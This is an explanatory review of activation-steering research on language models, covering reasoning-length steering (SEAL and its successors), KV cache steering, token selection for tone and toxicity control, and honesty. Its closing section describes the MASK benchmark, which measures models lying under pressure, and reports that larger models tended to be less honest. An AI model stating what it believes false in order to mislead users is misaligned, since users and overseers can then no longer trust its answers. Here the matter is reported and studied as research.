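Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, usually with a blank line between steps. A solution to a hard problem can contain hundreds of these breaks. A researcher can steer the model at each break, then measure the length of the working and check whether the answer is right. Unlike in the copying experiments, the model can still read the whole prompt as it writes.

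### How SEAL works

SEAL (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a method for reducing the needless rechecking that slows these models. It splits the model's reasoning at blank lines and sorts the steps by keyword. A step that begins with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach" is a transition, in which the model changes its method. A step that begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "verify" is a reflection, in which the model checks its work. All other steps count as execution, which moves the solution forward.

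Suppose a model has to count the multiples of 6 from 1 to 100. After restating the problem, it writes four steps:

| Step | Text | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 divided by 6 is 16, remainder 4, so there are 16. | Execution |
| 2 | Wait, let me check. 16 × 6 = 96, and the next multiple is 102. | Reflection |
| 3 | Alternatively, count the even multiples of 3. That also gives 16. | Transition |
| 4 | So the answer is 16. | Execution |

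To build the vector, Chen and colleagues had each model solve 1,000 training problems and recorded its activations at the blank lines. If H_E is the mean activation for execution steps and H_RT is the mean for reflection and transition steps together, the steering vector is

S = H_E − H_RT

When the model solves a new problem, they add this vector at every blank line and nowhere else:

h' = h + αS, with α = 1

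In the example, adding S at the blank line after step 1 makes the model more likely to go straight to step 4. Skipping steps 2 and 3 does no harm here, because step 1's answer of 16 is correct. But if step 1 had given 17, steering could have made the model skip the check that would have caught the mistake.

Chen and colleagues describe the blank line as the first token of a step in one passage and as a summary of the previous step in another. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether the vector represents what the model is about to do or has just done.

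### Accuracy and length

The table shows accuracy and average token count without and with SEAL. MATH-500 contains competition problems, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500 | 67.0% → 78.0% | 4,526 → 3,154 |
| | GSM8K | 74.1% → 82.0% | 2,015 → 999 |
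| | LiveCodeBench | 18.5% → 28.5% | 8,205 → 6,923 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | MATH-500 | 85.8% → 89.4% | 3,389 → 2,661 |
| | GSM8K | 88.0% → 88.4% | 1,142 → 811 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 44.5% → 51.7% | 6,856 → 5,974 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500 | 90.4% → 91.0% | 2,113 → 1,716 |
| | GSM8K | 95.4% → 95.7% | 698 → 525 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 62.5% → 63.5% | 6,016 → 5,309 |

Steering shortened the reasoning by 12 to 50 percent and raised accuracy in every reported comparison. The vector came only from math problems, so its effect on programming suggests it captures something general about how these models reason.

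SEAL's largest accuracy gains depend on the model always choosing the most probable token, which can trap it in a loop of repeated checks. When the researchers instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the 1.5B model scored 79.9 percent on MATH-500 without steering and 81.6 percent with it. Sampling alone raised this model's score slightly more than SEAL had without sampling. The programming gains held up better under sampling, where SEAL still raised the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench from 49.7 to 56.3 percent.

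Token limits also matter, because a model that runs out of tokens gets no credit. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested SEAL on the same 1.5B model under two limits. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.8 to 73.4 percent with 4,096 tokens, and from 18.2 to 42.6 percent with 1,024. The larger gain under the tighter limit suggests that SEAL helps partly by letting the model finish before it runs out of tokens.

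### Which breaks should define the vector

Keywords are a crude way to find the places where a model starts checking its work. Zhuang and colleagues took 541 breaks that keyword rules had labeled as reflection or transition and had the model continue from each one ten times. At 54 percent of the breaks, the labeled behavior never reappeared. It reappeared in at least eight of the ten continuations at only 36 breaks, so the researchers classify the other 93.3 percent as unstable.

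They then built the vector from the 36 stable breaks alone. Under the 1,024-token limit, this raised accuracy from 42.6 percent with SEAL to 49.6 percent. Vectors built from random sets of 36 breaks averaged 42.5 percent, so the gain came from choosing better breaks. After the researchers also removed directions related to the content of the questions, the filtered vector reached 78.4 percent under the 4,096-token limit, compared with 73.4 percent for SEAL. They chose the threshold of eight in ten using the same 500 test questions, which may exaggerate the gain slightly.

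An unstable break may still be labeled correctly, since a model that checks its work one time in five does check it that time. But if the activations at a break had already determined what kind of step came next, the model should have taken the same kind of step each time.

*VERS* reports a very different result for Qwen3-1.7B. When the model resumed from breaks that originally preceded a "Wait" step, it expressed doubt again in 96.5 percent of continuations. The keyword rules may explain part of the difference. A phrase such as "verify" can appear anywhere in a step, including in a sentence the model hadn't begun to prepare at the break. "Wait" comes immediately after the break, so the model only needs to predict the next token.

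In *RankGuide*, by Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), a small model writes most of the steps and a larger one takes over the difficult ones. The researchers found that when the small model was heading for a wrong answer, its activations over ten successive breaks tended to vary along fewer independent directions. They therefore built SEAL's vector only from solutions in which no stretch of ten breaks showed this reduced variation.

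Tian and colleagues tested both vectors only on the small model, using AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, each vector raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 10. On the 2025 problems, SEAL lowered it from 5 to 4, and the filtered vector left it at 5. This difference of one problem is weak evidence for their claim that SEAL is unstable. The filtered vector shortened the model's reasoning by 2.7 percent on the 2024 problems, while SEAL lengthened it by 1.9 percent. On the 2025 problems, the filtered vector shortened it by 8.5 percent and SEAL by 6.9 percent.

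In the two-model system, steering mainly reduced the number of steps. With the same rule for calling the larger model, a pair of DeepSeek models took 9 percent fewer steps and a pair of Qwen3 models took 17 percent fewer. The DeepSeek pair solved one more problem than it did without steering, and the Qwen3 pair solved the same number.

### SEAL as a baseline

Other researchers have found that SEAL shortens reasoning more reliably than it improves answers. In the *VERS* experiments, SEAL cut Qwen3-1.7B's token use by 18.6 percent on 400 competition problems but reduced accuracy by 1.75 percentage points. VERS, at half its usual strength, cut token use by 29.8 percent and reduced accuracy by 1.62 points. On 128 harder problems, SEAL cut token use by 3.7 percent and reduced accuracy by 4.3 points.

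In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied pruned models, which have many of their weights set to zero to reduce computation. These models often reach the right answer and then keep reasoning until they run out of tokens. Across six combinations of model and pruning level, SEAL raised average accuracy in four and lowered it in two. A vector built to make the model stop beat SEAL in all six by 1.1 to 3.0 points, although many of its gains on individual benchmarks were within the variation between runs.

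SEAL adds the same vector whatever the model's current state, which may be a weakness. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, trained a small network to choose a different shift for each activation. In their best case, accuracy was 6 points higher than with the next-best method, and the reasoning was 14.5 percent shorter. *SWEET* (2026) compares SEAL, on math problems that contain an irrelevant detail, with a method that edits the model's weights. SEAL was the best of four baselines but scored 2.84 points below the edited models.

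### A different step or only a missing "Wait"

The activations at a blank line determine the next token, so SEAL might work simply by making "Wait" less likely there, which would be a form of next-token capture.

Chen and colleagues compared SEAL with a penalty that lowers the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". On MATH-500, the penalty raised the 1.5B model's accuracy to 76.6 percent, close to SEAL's 78.0 percent, and shortened its reasoning almost as much, so most of the benefit didn't require steering. But the penalty made the model write more reflections and transitions that avoided the listed words, while SEAL reduced them. SEAL's vector therefore affects more than those words, though it may do this by making other openings, such as "So" or "Therefore", more likely.

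*VERS* reports a stricter comparison that bans opening words only at the breaks where the method would steer. The ban reduced token use by 24.8 percent and accuracy by 2.62 points, while full-strength steering reduced them by 32.2 percent and 3.12 points. Blocking the words thus achieved about three quarters of the token savings. In one example, when English doubt words were banned, the model checked its work in Chinese instead.

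The way VERS builds its steering vector also makes it possible to test what the vector means. VERS describes the model's activations just before the model expresses doubt, using a natural language autoencoder, the tool that changed a planned "rabbit" into a "mouse". It then edits the description, replacing the predicted doubt with a prediction that the solution will continue, converts both versions back into vectors, and takes the difference. The steering vector is the average of 35 such differences from one solution.

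One low-strength edit of this kind changed the next step as intended. Applied before "Wait" steps, it reduced the share of continuations that began with doubt from 96.5 to 74.2 percent, while a random vector of the same length reduced it only to 94.1 percent. The reverse edit, applied before ordinary steps, raised the share from 8.8 to 35.1 percent. These results show that the vector's direction matters, but the measure covers only the first sentence of the next step.

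Some evidence suggests that steering affects more than how a step opens. On 150 problems, the VERS vector and a difference-of-means vector each removed about 90 percent of the steps that began with doubt, but the VERS vector reduced the median length of the working by 55 percent and the other by only 27 percent. The VERS vector must also have changed something else, such as how long the remaining steps were or how soon the model stopped.

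*VERS* also tests whether the effect lasts through the altered activations or through the words already written. It runs 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the added vectors, on identical text. The probability changed by less than 20 percent for 99.1 percent of later tokens. The altered activations had little direct influence on later text, so most of the lasting effect must have come from the words. The remaining 0.9 percent of tokens could still matter if they include the openings of later steps.

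The simplest explanation is that steering changes the opening of the next step, which largely determines what kind of step it is. The model then continues from text with fewer doubts. Under this explanation, the model need not have planned the whole step at the break, let alone the rest of the solution. Forcing each steered step to begin with its unsteered opening would test this more directly.

### Changing the stored context once

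SEAL has to act at every break. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) instead make one change before the model starts its answer. They want the opposite effect, which is to get step-by-step reasoning from models that tend to answer briefly.

When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes a key and a value for it. The key affects how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The model stores both in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

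The researchers compare prompts whose worked examples include reasoning with prompts whose examples give only answers. They average the differences between the keys at the last token of each prompt, and do the same for the values. Then they process a new prompt and change the stored key K and value V at its last token, in every layer:

K' = K + c_k S_k

V' = V + c_v S_v

Here S_k and S_v are the average differences, and c_k and c_v set the strengths. Because the model has already computed these stored entries, changing them in one layer doesn't alter the entries in the next. By contrast, a vector added to the residual stream passes through all the remaining layers, where its effect can grow. When researchers steer repeatedly, each new vector acts on text that earlier steering has changed.

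The method made answers longer, as intended. Llama 3.1 8B's average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens. Across six models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 combinations when the models always chose the most probable token, but in only 14 when they sampled tokens. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, sampled accuracy fell slightly in five of the six models despite the longer reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B did better, improving from 66.2 to 73.6 percent on a set of competition problems.

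Belitsky and colleagues describe the method as stable because moderate changes to its settings shifted accuracy by only a few points. But the benefit was also small in their test of Llama 3.2 1B on science questions. Steering raised accuracy from 53.7 to 55.0 percent in the main experiment, while setting c_v above 8 reduced it to below 52 percent, so a poor setting could eliminate the gain.

It has a clearer advantage in speed. It took about 10 milliseconds to generate a token, the same as without steering, while ordinary activation steering took about 15. It was also more accurate than activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations. But the two methods change different quantities in different numbers of layers, so this comparison doesn't show that steering once is better than steering repeatedly.

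The researchers also built vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested them on a model with 360 million parameters. The model adopted a step-by-step style in 95 percent of its answers and reasoned by analogy in 90 percent, but it labeled its premises and inferences as intended in only 15 percent. All the analogical answers began with "Just like". The change to the cache lasts throughout an answer, but here the opening words alone might sustain the style. Restoring the original cache after the first sentence would help separate the two explanations.

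### The missing comparison of positions

Control experiments show that the direction of the vector matters. Chen and colleagues tested a vector that weakens execution steps instead, and it reduced the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8 to 65.0 percent. *VERS* added random vectors at the same breaks, and these left the working as long as before or made it longer.

It is less clear whether steering works better at the breaks than elsewhere. Chen, Zhuang and Tian and their colleagues did not compare steering at the breaks with adding the same vector at every token or at randomly chosen tokens, so SEAL's results show only that this can work. Nguyen and colleagues added their vector at every token and got better results than SEAL, but that vector was different and was built for another purpose.

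*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) provides the closest test of whether it matters where steering is applied. The study steered ordinary language models to reason more like reasoning models. Steering at tokens selected with a sparse autoencoder closed about 77 percent of the accuracy gap between the two. Steering at random tokens closed 28 percent of the gap for a 32B model and widened it by 8 percent for a 1.5B model. Position mattered in that system, but the selected tokens were not specifically breaks between steps.

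Researchers can also extract steering vectors from places other than breaks. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, averaged activations over the token before a behavior and the beginning of the behavior. Adding the resulting vectors made models backtrack or express uncertainty more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. The experiments did not measure whether the answers improved.

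### From reasoning style to tone, topic and honesty

Reasoning style is unusually well suited to boundary steering. At each break, the model either continues or checks its work, and the first word after it often shows which. A topic vector would have to overcome the prompt, but a math prompt usually doesn't require the model to check its work.

Tone has to last through a whole passage, but the *VERS* results suggest that changing the activations at a break would have little direct influence on later words. Steering again at each new sentence could renew the effect, though between those points the tone would have to carry over through the words already written.

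The results apply least well to honesty. Making a model check its work less often gives it no information about which answer is true, and could remove a check that would have corrected a false statement. Making it check more often might help, but a model can still repeat a false answer after checking it.

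## Steering tone: when to read the vector and which tokens to change

To steer tone, researchers have to choose which tokens to read the vector from and which to add it to. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments on emotions, writing styles, personality traits and toxic language.

### Reading the vector before or after the behavior

Ye and colleagues found that vectors from the end of a prompt work better than vectors averaged over answers. They tested 20 targets. Eleven were subjects the model had to bring up, such as cats or coffee. Seven were styles, such as happy, angry or full of emoji. The other two were refusing to answer and writing readable nonsense. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

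For each target, they built vectors from 16 example texts and added them while the model answered everyday questions such as "What supports creativity?" Another language model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and stayed readable, so "cat cat cat" was a failure. The table gives the average success rate for vectors from three kinds of text.

| Text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
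|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Subjects, styles, refusal and nonsense each count for a quarter of these averages. The researchers kept the best layers and strength for each vector, which exaggerates success. But when they chose these settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, vectors read at the end of the prompt still beat vectors averaged over the answer by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

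A further test used vectors read partway through an answer, just before the target would appear. One prompt ends with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", and the instruction and examples before it make "dog" the likely next word. Vectors from the last token of such prompts worked best in all three models.

Ye and colleagues call this place an execution boundary. In this example it falls in the middle of a sentence, so it need not be a discourse boundary, and the results don't show that the start of a sentence or paragraph is special.

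### Why averaged answers sometimes work

Averaging over the prompt and answer succeeded more than twice as often as averaging over the answer alone. In Qwen2.5 it did slightly better than using the end of the prompt, at 52.7 percent versus 50.6 percent. The prompt tokens can't explain all of this, since averaging over them alone succeeded only 33.3 percent of the time overall. Answer tokens therefore seem useful when the instruction that called for the behavior is still in the model's context.

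Ye and colleagues explain this by noting that a token in the middle of a cheerful answer has cheerful words on both sides, so its activations may reflect both what the model has written and what it is about to write. To separate the two, they used 16 tasks that end once the model has answered, such as giving "small" as the opposite of "big". In these tasks, vectors from just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over a text that contained the answer.

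They also took the vectors averaged over prompts and answers and removed the component along an execution-boundary vector for the same target. Success fell from 52.1 to 30.5 percent in Gemma, from 52.7 to 33.4 percent in Qwen and from 23.1 to 14.9 percent in Llama. They conclude that the averaged vectors work partly because they contain information about what the model is preparing to do. The test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any two vectors that make a model cheerful probably share a direction for cheerfulness, whichever tokens they come from, and removing that direction from either vector would weaken its effect.

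### Subtracting the end of the prompt

Activations at an execution boundary also reflect the question, the chat format and the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues remove this material with a method they call tail subtraction. They run the model on the full prompt, with its instruction and examples, then on only the last question and the unfinished answer. If h_full and h_tail are the activations at the last token of each, the contribution of one example is

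h_full − h_tail

In the example about stress, both texts end with "I feel less stressed with my", but only the full one leads the model to predict "dog". Subtracting the other text's activations from the full text's cancels much of what the unfinished sentence contributes and leaves what the instruction and examples added. Averaging these differences gives the steering vector.

The table compares tail subtraction with averaging the boundary activations alone and with the usual difference of means.

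| Model | Average alone | Minus neutral examples | Minus matched tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

In Gemma and Llama, choosing a better text to subtract raised success about as much as choosing between reading the vector at the end of the prompt and averaging it over the answer. So when two studies disagree about where to read a vector, the reason may be that they subtract different texts.

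### The persona vectors recipe

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues built vectors for character traits by averaging over the model's responses. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier paper, using a small set of traits, reached a different conclusion from theirs about source texts.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes how to compute a vector for a trait. The researcher tells the model to show the trait in one system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and to show the opposite in another. The researcher then discards responses that fail to meet a threshold on either of two scores, averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, and subtracts the mean for one prompt from the mean for the other.

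The persona recipe differs from the answer-only condition that did so badly in Ye and colleagues' experiment. In the persona recipe, the model generates each response after a system prompt, so the instruction can influence every token in the average. In the answer-only condition, the model processes the answer without any instruction. The closest match among their six conditions is the average over prompt and answer, though that average includes the prompt's own tokens. It did nearly as well as reading the vector at the end of the prompt. The persona recipe also always subtracts an opposite, while Ye and colleagues' figures average over several ways of building a vector, some of which subtract nothing.

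A subject such as coffee can appear in a single word, but a trait may show throughout a response. *SYNC* (2026), which combines several personas in one model, averages over the whole response for this reason. The reasoning is plausible for tone, but it isn't experimental evidence. *Persona Matters* (2026), which studies how steering affects short school answers and their grading, computes vectors from the prompt average, the response average and the last prompt token, but reports results only for the response average.

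For tone, the evidence doesn't show whether it is better to read the vector at the last prompt token or average it over the response. A direct test would compare the two at equal readability, using the same system prompt, traits and subtraction.

### A prompt does not push every token equally

Most researchers add a steering vector with equal strength at every token, whichever vector they choose. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked whether a prompt changes the activations this evenly. They instructed a model to write a response showing some trait, then ran that same response through the model with and without the instruction. The difference in activations at each token measures the instruction's effect there.

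In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic, meaning to flatter or agree too readily, had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same unevenness for other traits and models. They then trained a small function to set the steering strength from the activation at each token:

h' = h + α λ(h) v, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The function computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, adds a constant b, and replaces a negative result with zero. Where λ is zero, the model runs as usual. One way to train the function is to make the steered activations match those the instruction produces. Across three benchmarks, the resulting methods outperformed existing forms of activation steering, especially when the researchers required the text to stay coherent.

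An instruction to adopt a tone thus acts mainly through certain tokens. These could include the first tokens of sentences, but a method that learns the steering strength from the activations doesn't need information about where sentences begin.

### Steering a random half of the tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* randomly chooses which tokens to steer, to test whether the choice matters. The method adds the vector to each token's activations with probability p, so at p = 0.5 it steers about half of the tokens.

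The experiments reduced toxic language in continuations of hostile internet text and added fear or sadness to continuations of neutral text. The vector combined ten sparse autoencoder features that were more active on examples of the target tone than on neutral text. Each continuation was up to 128 tokens long, and separate classifiers scored its toxicity or emotion.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens achieved more than 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Changing emotions required steering more tokens, with 70 percent of them giving more than 75 percent of the full gain in fear and sadness. Similarly, in Gemma 2 2B, steering half of the tokens achieved 90 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering nine tenths of them, but only 43 percent of the gain in fear.

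Removing a tone may take fewer interventions than adding one, because the model only has to avoid certain words, whereas to add fear it has to write about something frightening. In one example, the text begins "Keep in mind this" and the unsteered model continues with a programming tutorial. The model writes about a dark hiking trail and a bear attack when every token is steered, and about catching COVID-19 when half of them are.

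Adding a vector throughout a text can therefore change the text's meaning, in Faigley and Witte's sense, as well as its wording, so a change in meaning isn't evidence that the steering acted at a boundary.

### Steering only the opening

The same paper also tests adding the vector only to the first 32 or 64 tokens. At the same nominal p, random token steering had a larger effect. For fear in Llama, with p = 0.5, its gain was roughly twice that from steering the first 32 tokens.

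This comparison is misleading because p means something different in the two methods. In random token steering, p is the chance of steering each token, so at p = 0.5 nearly every text gets some steering. In the window method, p is the chance of steering the text at all. At p = 0.5, half of the texts get the vector throughout the window and the other half get no steering, which weakens the average effect.

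For Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports enough detail to correct for this. Unsteered texts contribute no gain on average, so dividing the average gain by the share of texts steered gives the effect on a text that did get the vector. With a 64-token window and p = 0.5, for instance, toxicity fell by 0.108 on average, which is

0.108 / 0.5 = 0.216

per steered text. The table makes the same correction to the share of tokens steered. The effects are changes in the classifiers' probabilities.

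| Tokens steered | Share of the text | Toxicity reduction | Fear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 | 27% | 0.210 | 0.100 |
| Random | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 | 52% | 0.216 | 0.184 |

After the correction, changing tokens in the opening window reduces toxicity about as much as changing random tokens, and it increases fear more. Other values of p give mostly similar results, although the estimated fear gain ranges from 0.08 to 0.12 for the 32-token window and from 0.10 to 0.18 for the 64-token window. Results vary enough between runs that none of these differences is reliable on its own.

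The advantage for fear makes sense if the opening determines what the text is about. Once the model has begun a story about a bear attack, later sentences will probably be fearful without further steering. But 32 tokens can cover a sentence or two, so the result is better evidence for steering early than for steering at a boundary.

### A controller that steers when the tone slips

Choosing tokens at random doesn't account for whether the text already has the intended tone. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) introduced two methods that do. Both measure a token's alignment, which is how far its activation points along the steering direction before that token is steered. CFP, the simpler method, steers the tokens with the lowest alignment. CLABS also uses the alignment of recent tokens.

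CLABS works like a thermostat that responds to the current temperature and to how cold the room has been lately. It first expresses alignment as s, the number of standard deviations above or below its typical value. At each token, it then makes three calculations:

e = s* − s

ē = (1 − β) × (previous ē) + βe

p = p₀ + κ_p e + κ_i ē

The first gives the shortfall e from a target level s*. The second updates ē, a running average of the shortfall in which recent tokens count most. The third gives the probability of steering at this token, which CLABS sets to 0 if the result is negative and to 1 if it exceeds 1. CLABS then adds the vector with that probability, always at the same strength.

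Eshraghi and colleagues set s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2. They tune p₀ so that the method steers a chosen share of tokens overall, which they call its budget. Suppose tuning gives p₀ = 0.2 and the model is writing a passage that should be sad. The first token is on target, the next three fall short and the fifth overshoots.

| Token | Alignment s | Shortfall e | Running average ē | Probability p |
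|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

At the second token, for example, the running average is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72. In a real text, steering at the second token would also affect the third token's alignment, which this example holds fixed.

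Most of the change in probability comes from the current token. The running average raises it only from 0.72 to 0.75 over three tokens. With these settings, the response to a lasting shortfall can be at most 20 percent larger than the response to a momentary one.

### Can the controller overshoot?

A controller that reacts too strongly can swing back and forth around its target. To study this, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that alignment at the next token follows

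s_next = φs + (1 − φ)s₀ + gm + noise

Here φ is the share of the current alignment that carries over, s₀ is the level the text would settle at without steering, and g is the boost from steering one token. As before, m is 1 if the method steers and 0 otherwise.

They prove that the average alignment settles down, without growing swings, if two conditions hold:

0 ≤ φ − gκ_p < 1

gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκ_p) / β

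With their settings, the first condition becomes g ≤ φ, so steering one token must not raise the next token's alignment by more than the share that carries over. The left side of the second condition is then 0.2g and the right side is at least 9, so any model that meets the first condition also meets the second. Even when both hold, a small gap from the target usually remains, because the running average gives old shortfalls less and less weight and can't build up a large enough correction to close it.

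The proof applies only while the calculated probability stays between 0 and 1. Since κ_p = 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment is enough to move the probability across that whole range, so ordinary variation between tokens would probably push it past the limits often, as at the fifth token in the example. The proof is a useful check on the design, but the evidence that CLABS works comes from the experiments.

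### Results at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, again with toxicity, fear and sadness. Every method used the same vector at the same strength and steered nearly the same share of tokens, so the methods differed only in which tokens they steered.

CFP and CLABS had the largest effects in all six combinations of model and target. When steering the fewest tokens, they had two to three times the effect of choosing tokens at random or steering where the model is uncertain about the next word. For the two emotions, steering about half of the tokens with CLABS achieved 89 to 92 percent of the effect of steering every token.

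Fluency was measured by the perplexity of answers to general instructions. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. The table compares steering none, about half, and all of the tokens.

| Target and model | None | Random half | CLABS half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | 23.0 | 30.2 | 23.9 | 41.2 |
| Less toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 27.8 | 22.3 | 36.9 |
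| Fear, Gemma 2 2B | 23.0 | 33.1 | 25.4 | 48.6 |
| Sadness, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 40.3 |

CLABS therefore changed the behavior more than choosing tokens at random did, and damaged fluency less. Its answers also remained useful when the target was lower toxicity. For Gemma, two language models acting as judges preferred the CLABS answers to unsteered ones in about 56 percent of comparisons, but preferred answers with every token steered to unsteered ones in only 43 and 45 percent. When the target was fear, which suits a request for advice less well, the judges preferred the CLABS answers in only 45 and 46 percent.

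The comparison with steering every token is less fair because both cases used the same strength. A weaker vector at every token might also reach 90 percent of the full effect with much better fluency.

A separate experiment on Gemma measured what each part of CLABS adds when half the tokens are steered in texts of up to 64 tokens. Toxicity fell by 0.12 when those tokens were chosen at random, 0.15 when they were chosen using only the running average, 0.21 using only the current shortfall, and 0.24 using both. Most of the gain over random choice therefore came from the current token's shortfall.

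In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, however, steering randomly chosen tokens reduced toxicity by 0.237 with the same model and budget, about as much as CLABS did here. That experiment allowed texts twice as long and used different examples to build the vector. Such details can evidently matter as much as the choice of tokens.

The classifiers may also be partly measuring topic instead of tone. Asked to continue "Let's be friends!!" with fear, the model steered by CLABS wrote "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear'" and went on to discuss public speaking. This text discusses fear in a calm tone, but a classifier could still score it as fearful because of its subject.

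### Too early, too late or just before the word

CLABS uses only the activations to decide when to steer. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* relates the timing to sentence structure. Its target is verb tense, which is simpler than tone because a specific word shows it.

In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to copy short sentences. In another, it had to change their tense after seeing two examples. The researchers tried to force the past tense by adding the same vector at different places. The table shows what the model wrote when it should have written "It is snowing."

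| Where they added the vector | Copying a sentence | Changing past to present |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Every step of the new sentence | It was a day… | It was a year… |
| "It", just before the new verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| The new verb's own tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |

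Steering at "It" worked in both tasks. Steering at the verb was too late because the model had already written "is". Steering at every step produced the past tense but disrupted the rest of the sentence.

The last token of the prompt is a separator that marks the discourse boundary immediately before the new sentence. Adding the vector there had no effect in either task, but adding the same vector one token later worked. A change at the separator directly affects only the choice of "It", which is the same in both tenses, and its influence on the verb through attention was too weak.

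This part of the study covers only two tenses and three example sentences per task, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. A larger vector at the separator might also have worked. When the models could write any sentence, steering at every step produced the intended tense in readable sentences 94 to 96 percent of the time, so it does not always cause damage.

If tone behaves like tense, the best moment to steer is just before a word that could express the tone. A sentence may have several such words, far from its beginning. Steering at a sentence boundary would then be right only when the opening sets the tone, as "Unfortunately" does, or when the model plans the tone of the whole sentence in advance.

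### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have tested whether steering tone at sentence or paragraph boundaries works better than steering the same number of tokens elsewhere. Eshraghi and colleagues compared methods that select tokens at random, by alignment, by the model's uncertainty or by how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation, but none that selects them by sentence or paragraph breaks.

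We can learn little about steering at sentence boundaries from the weak results of the uncertainty methods. These methods measure the uncertainty behind one word and steer only after the model has chosen that word. The first word of a sentence is often hard to predict, but if they steered there, they would act on that word instead of the period or newline before it, so they could change only what follows the word.

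The smallest budget in these experiments, 10 percent of tokens, is also too large to test changing only sentence or paragraph boundaries. A passage of 128 tokens might contain six sentence boundaries, or about 5 percent of its tokens, and one or two paragraph breaks. With a 5 percent budget, the choice of tokens could matter more than it does at 50 percent, but each changed token would also have to influence a longer stretch of text.

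A suitable experiment would add the same vector at the same number of tokens per text under four schedules: at sentence boundaries, three tokens after each boundary, at random, and where alignment is lowest. Comparing the first two would show whether the boundary itself matters or only the even spacing. Researchers should tune the strength separately for each schedule and also check for persistence and next-token capture.

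## Steering toward honest answers

Readers can't tell from a text's words alone whether it is honest, the way they can recognize a gloomy tone. A model is honest if it says what it represents as true, and accurate if what it represents as true is correct. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" is honest but inaccurate. If the same model answers "Canberra" to mislead the user, it is dishonest even though the answer is correct.

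### How MASK measures honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that a model makes to get someone to accept it as true, and that differs from the model's belief. It treats a belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no questions they add two indirect questions as a check. They also give the model a prompt that creates pressure to lie, for instance by asking for material that a false figure would strengthen. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answers. The honesty score is

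1 − (share of examples in which the model lies)

The benchmark doesn't count evasive replies as lies or measure lying by omission, so a model can score well by avoiding the question. In the original study, no model openly stated its belief under pressure in more than 46 percent of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

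### Building an honesty direction

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which uses probes to choose which components of a model to steer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, also use a probe, but to choose which tokens to steer.

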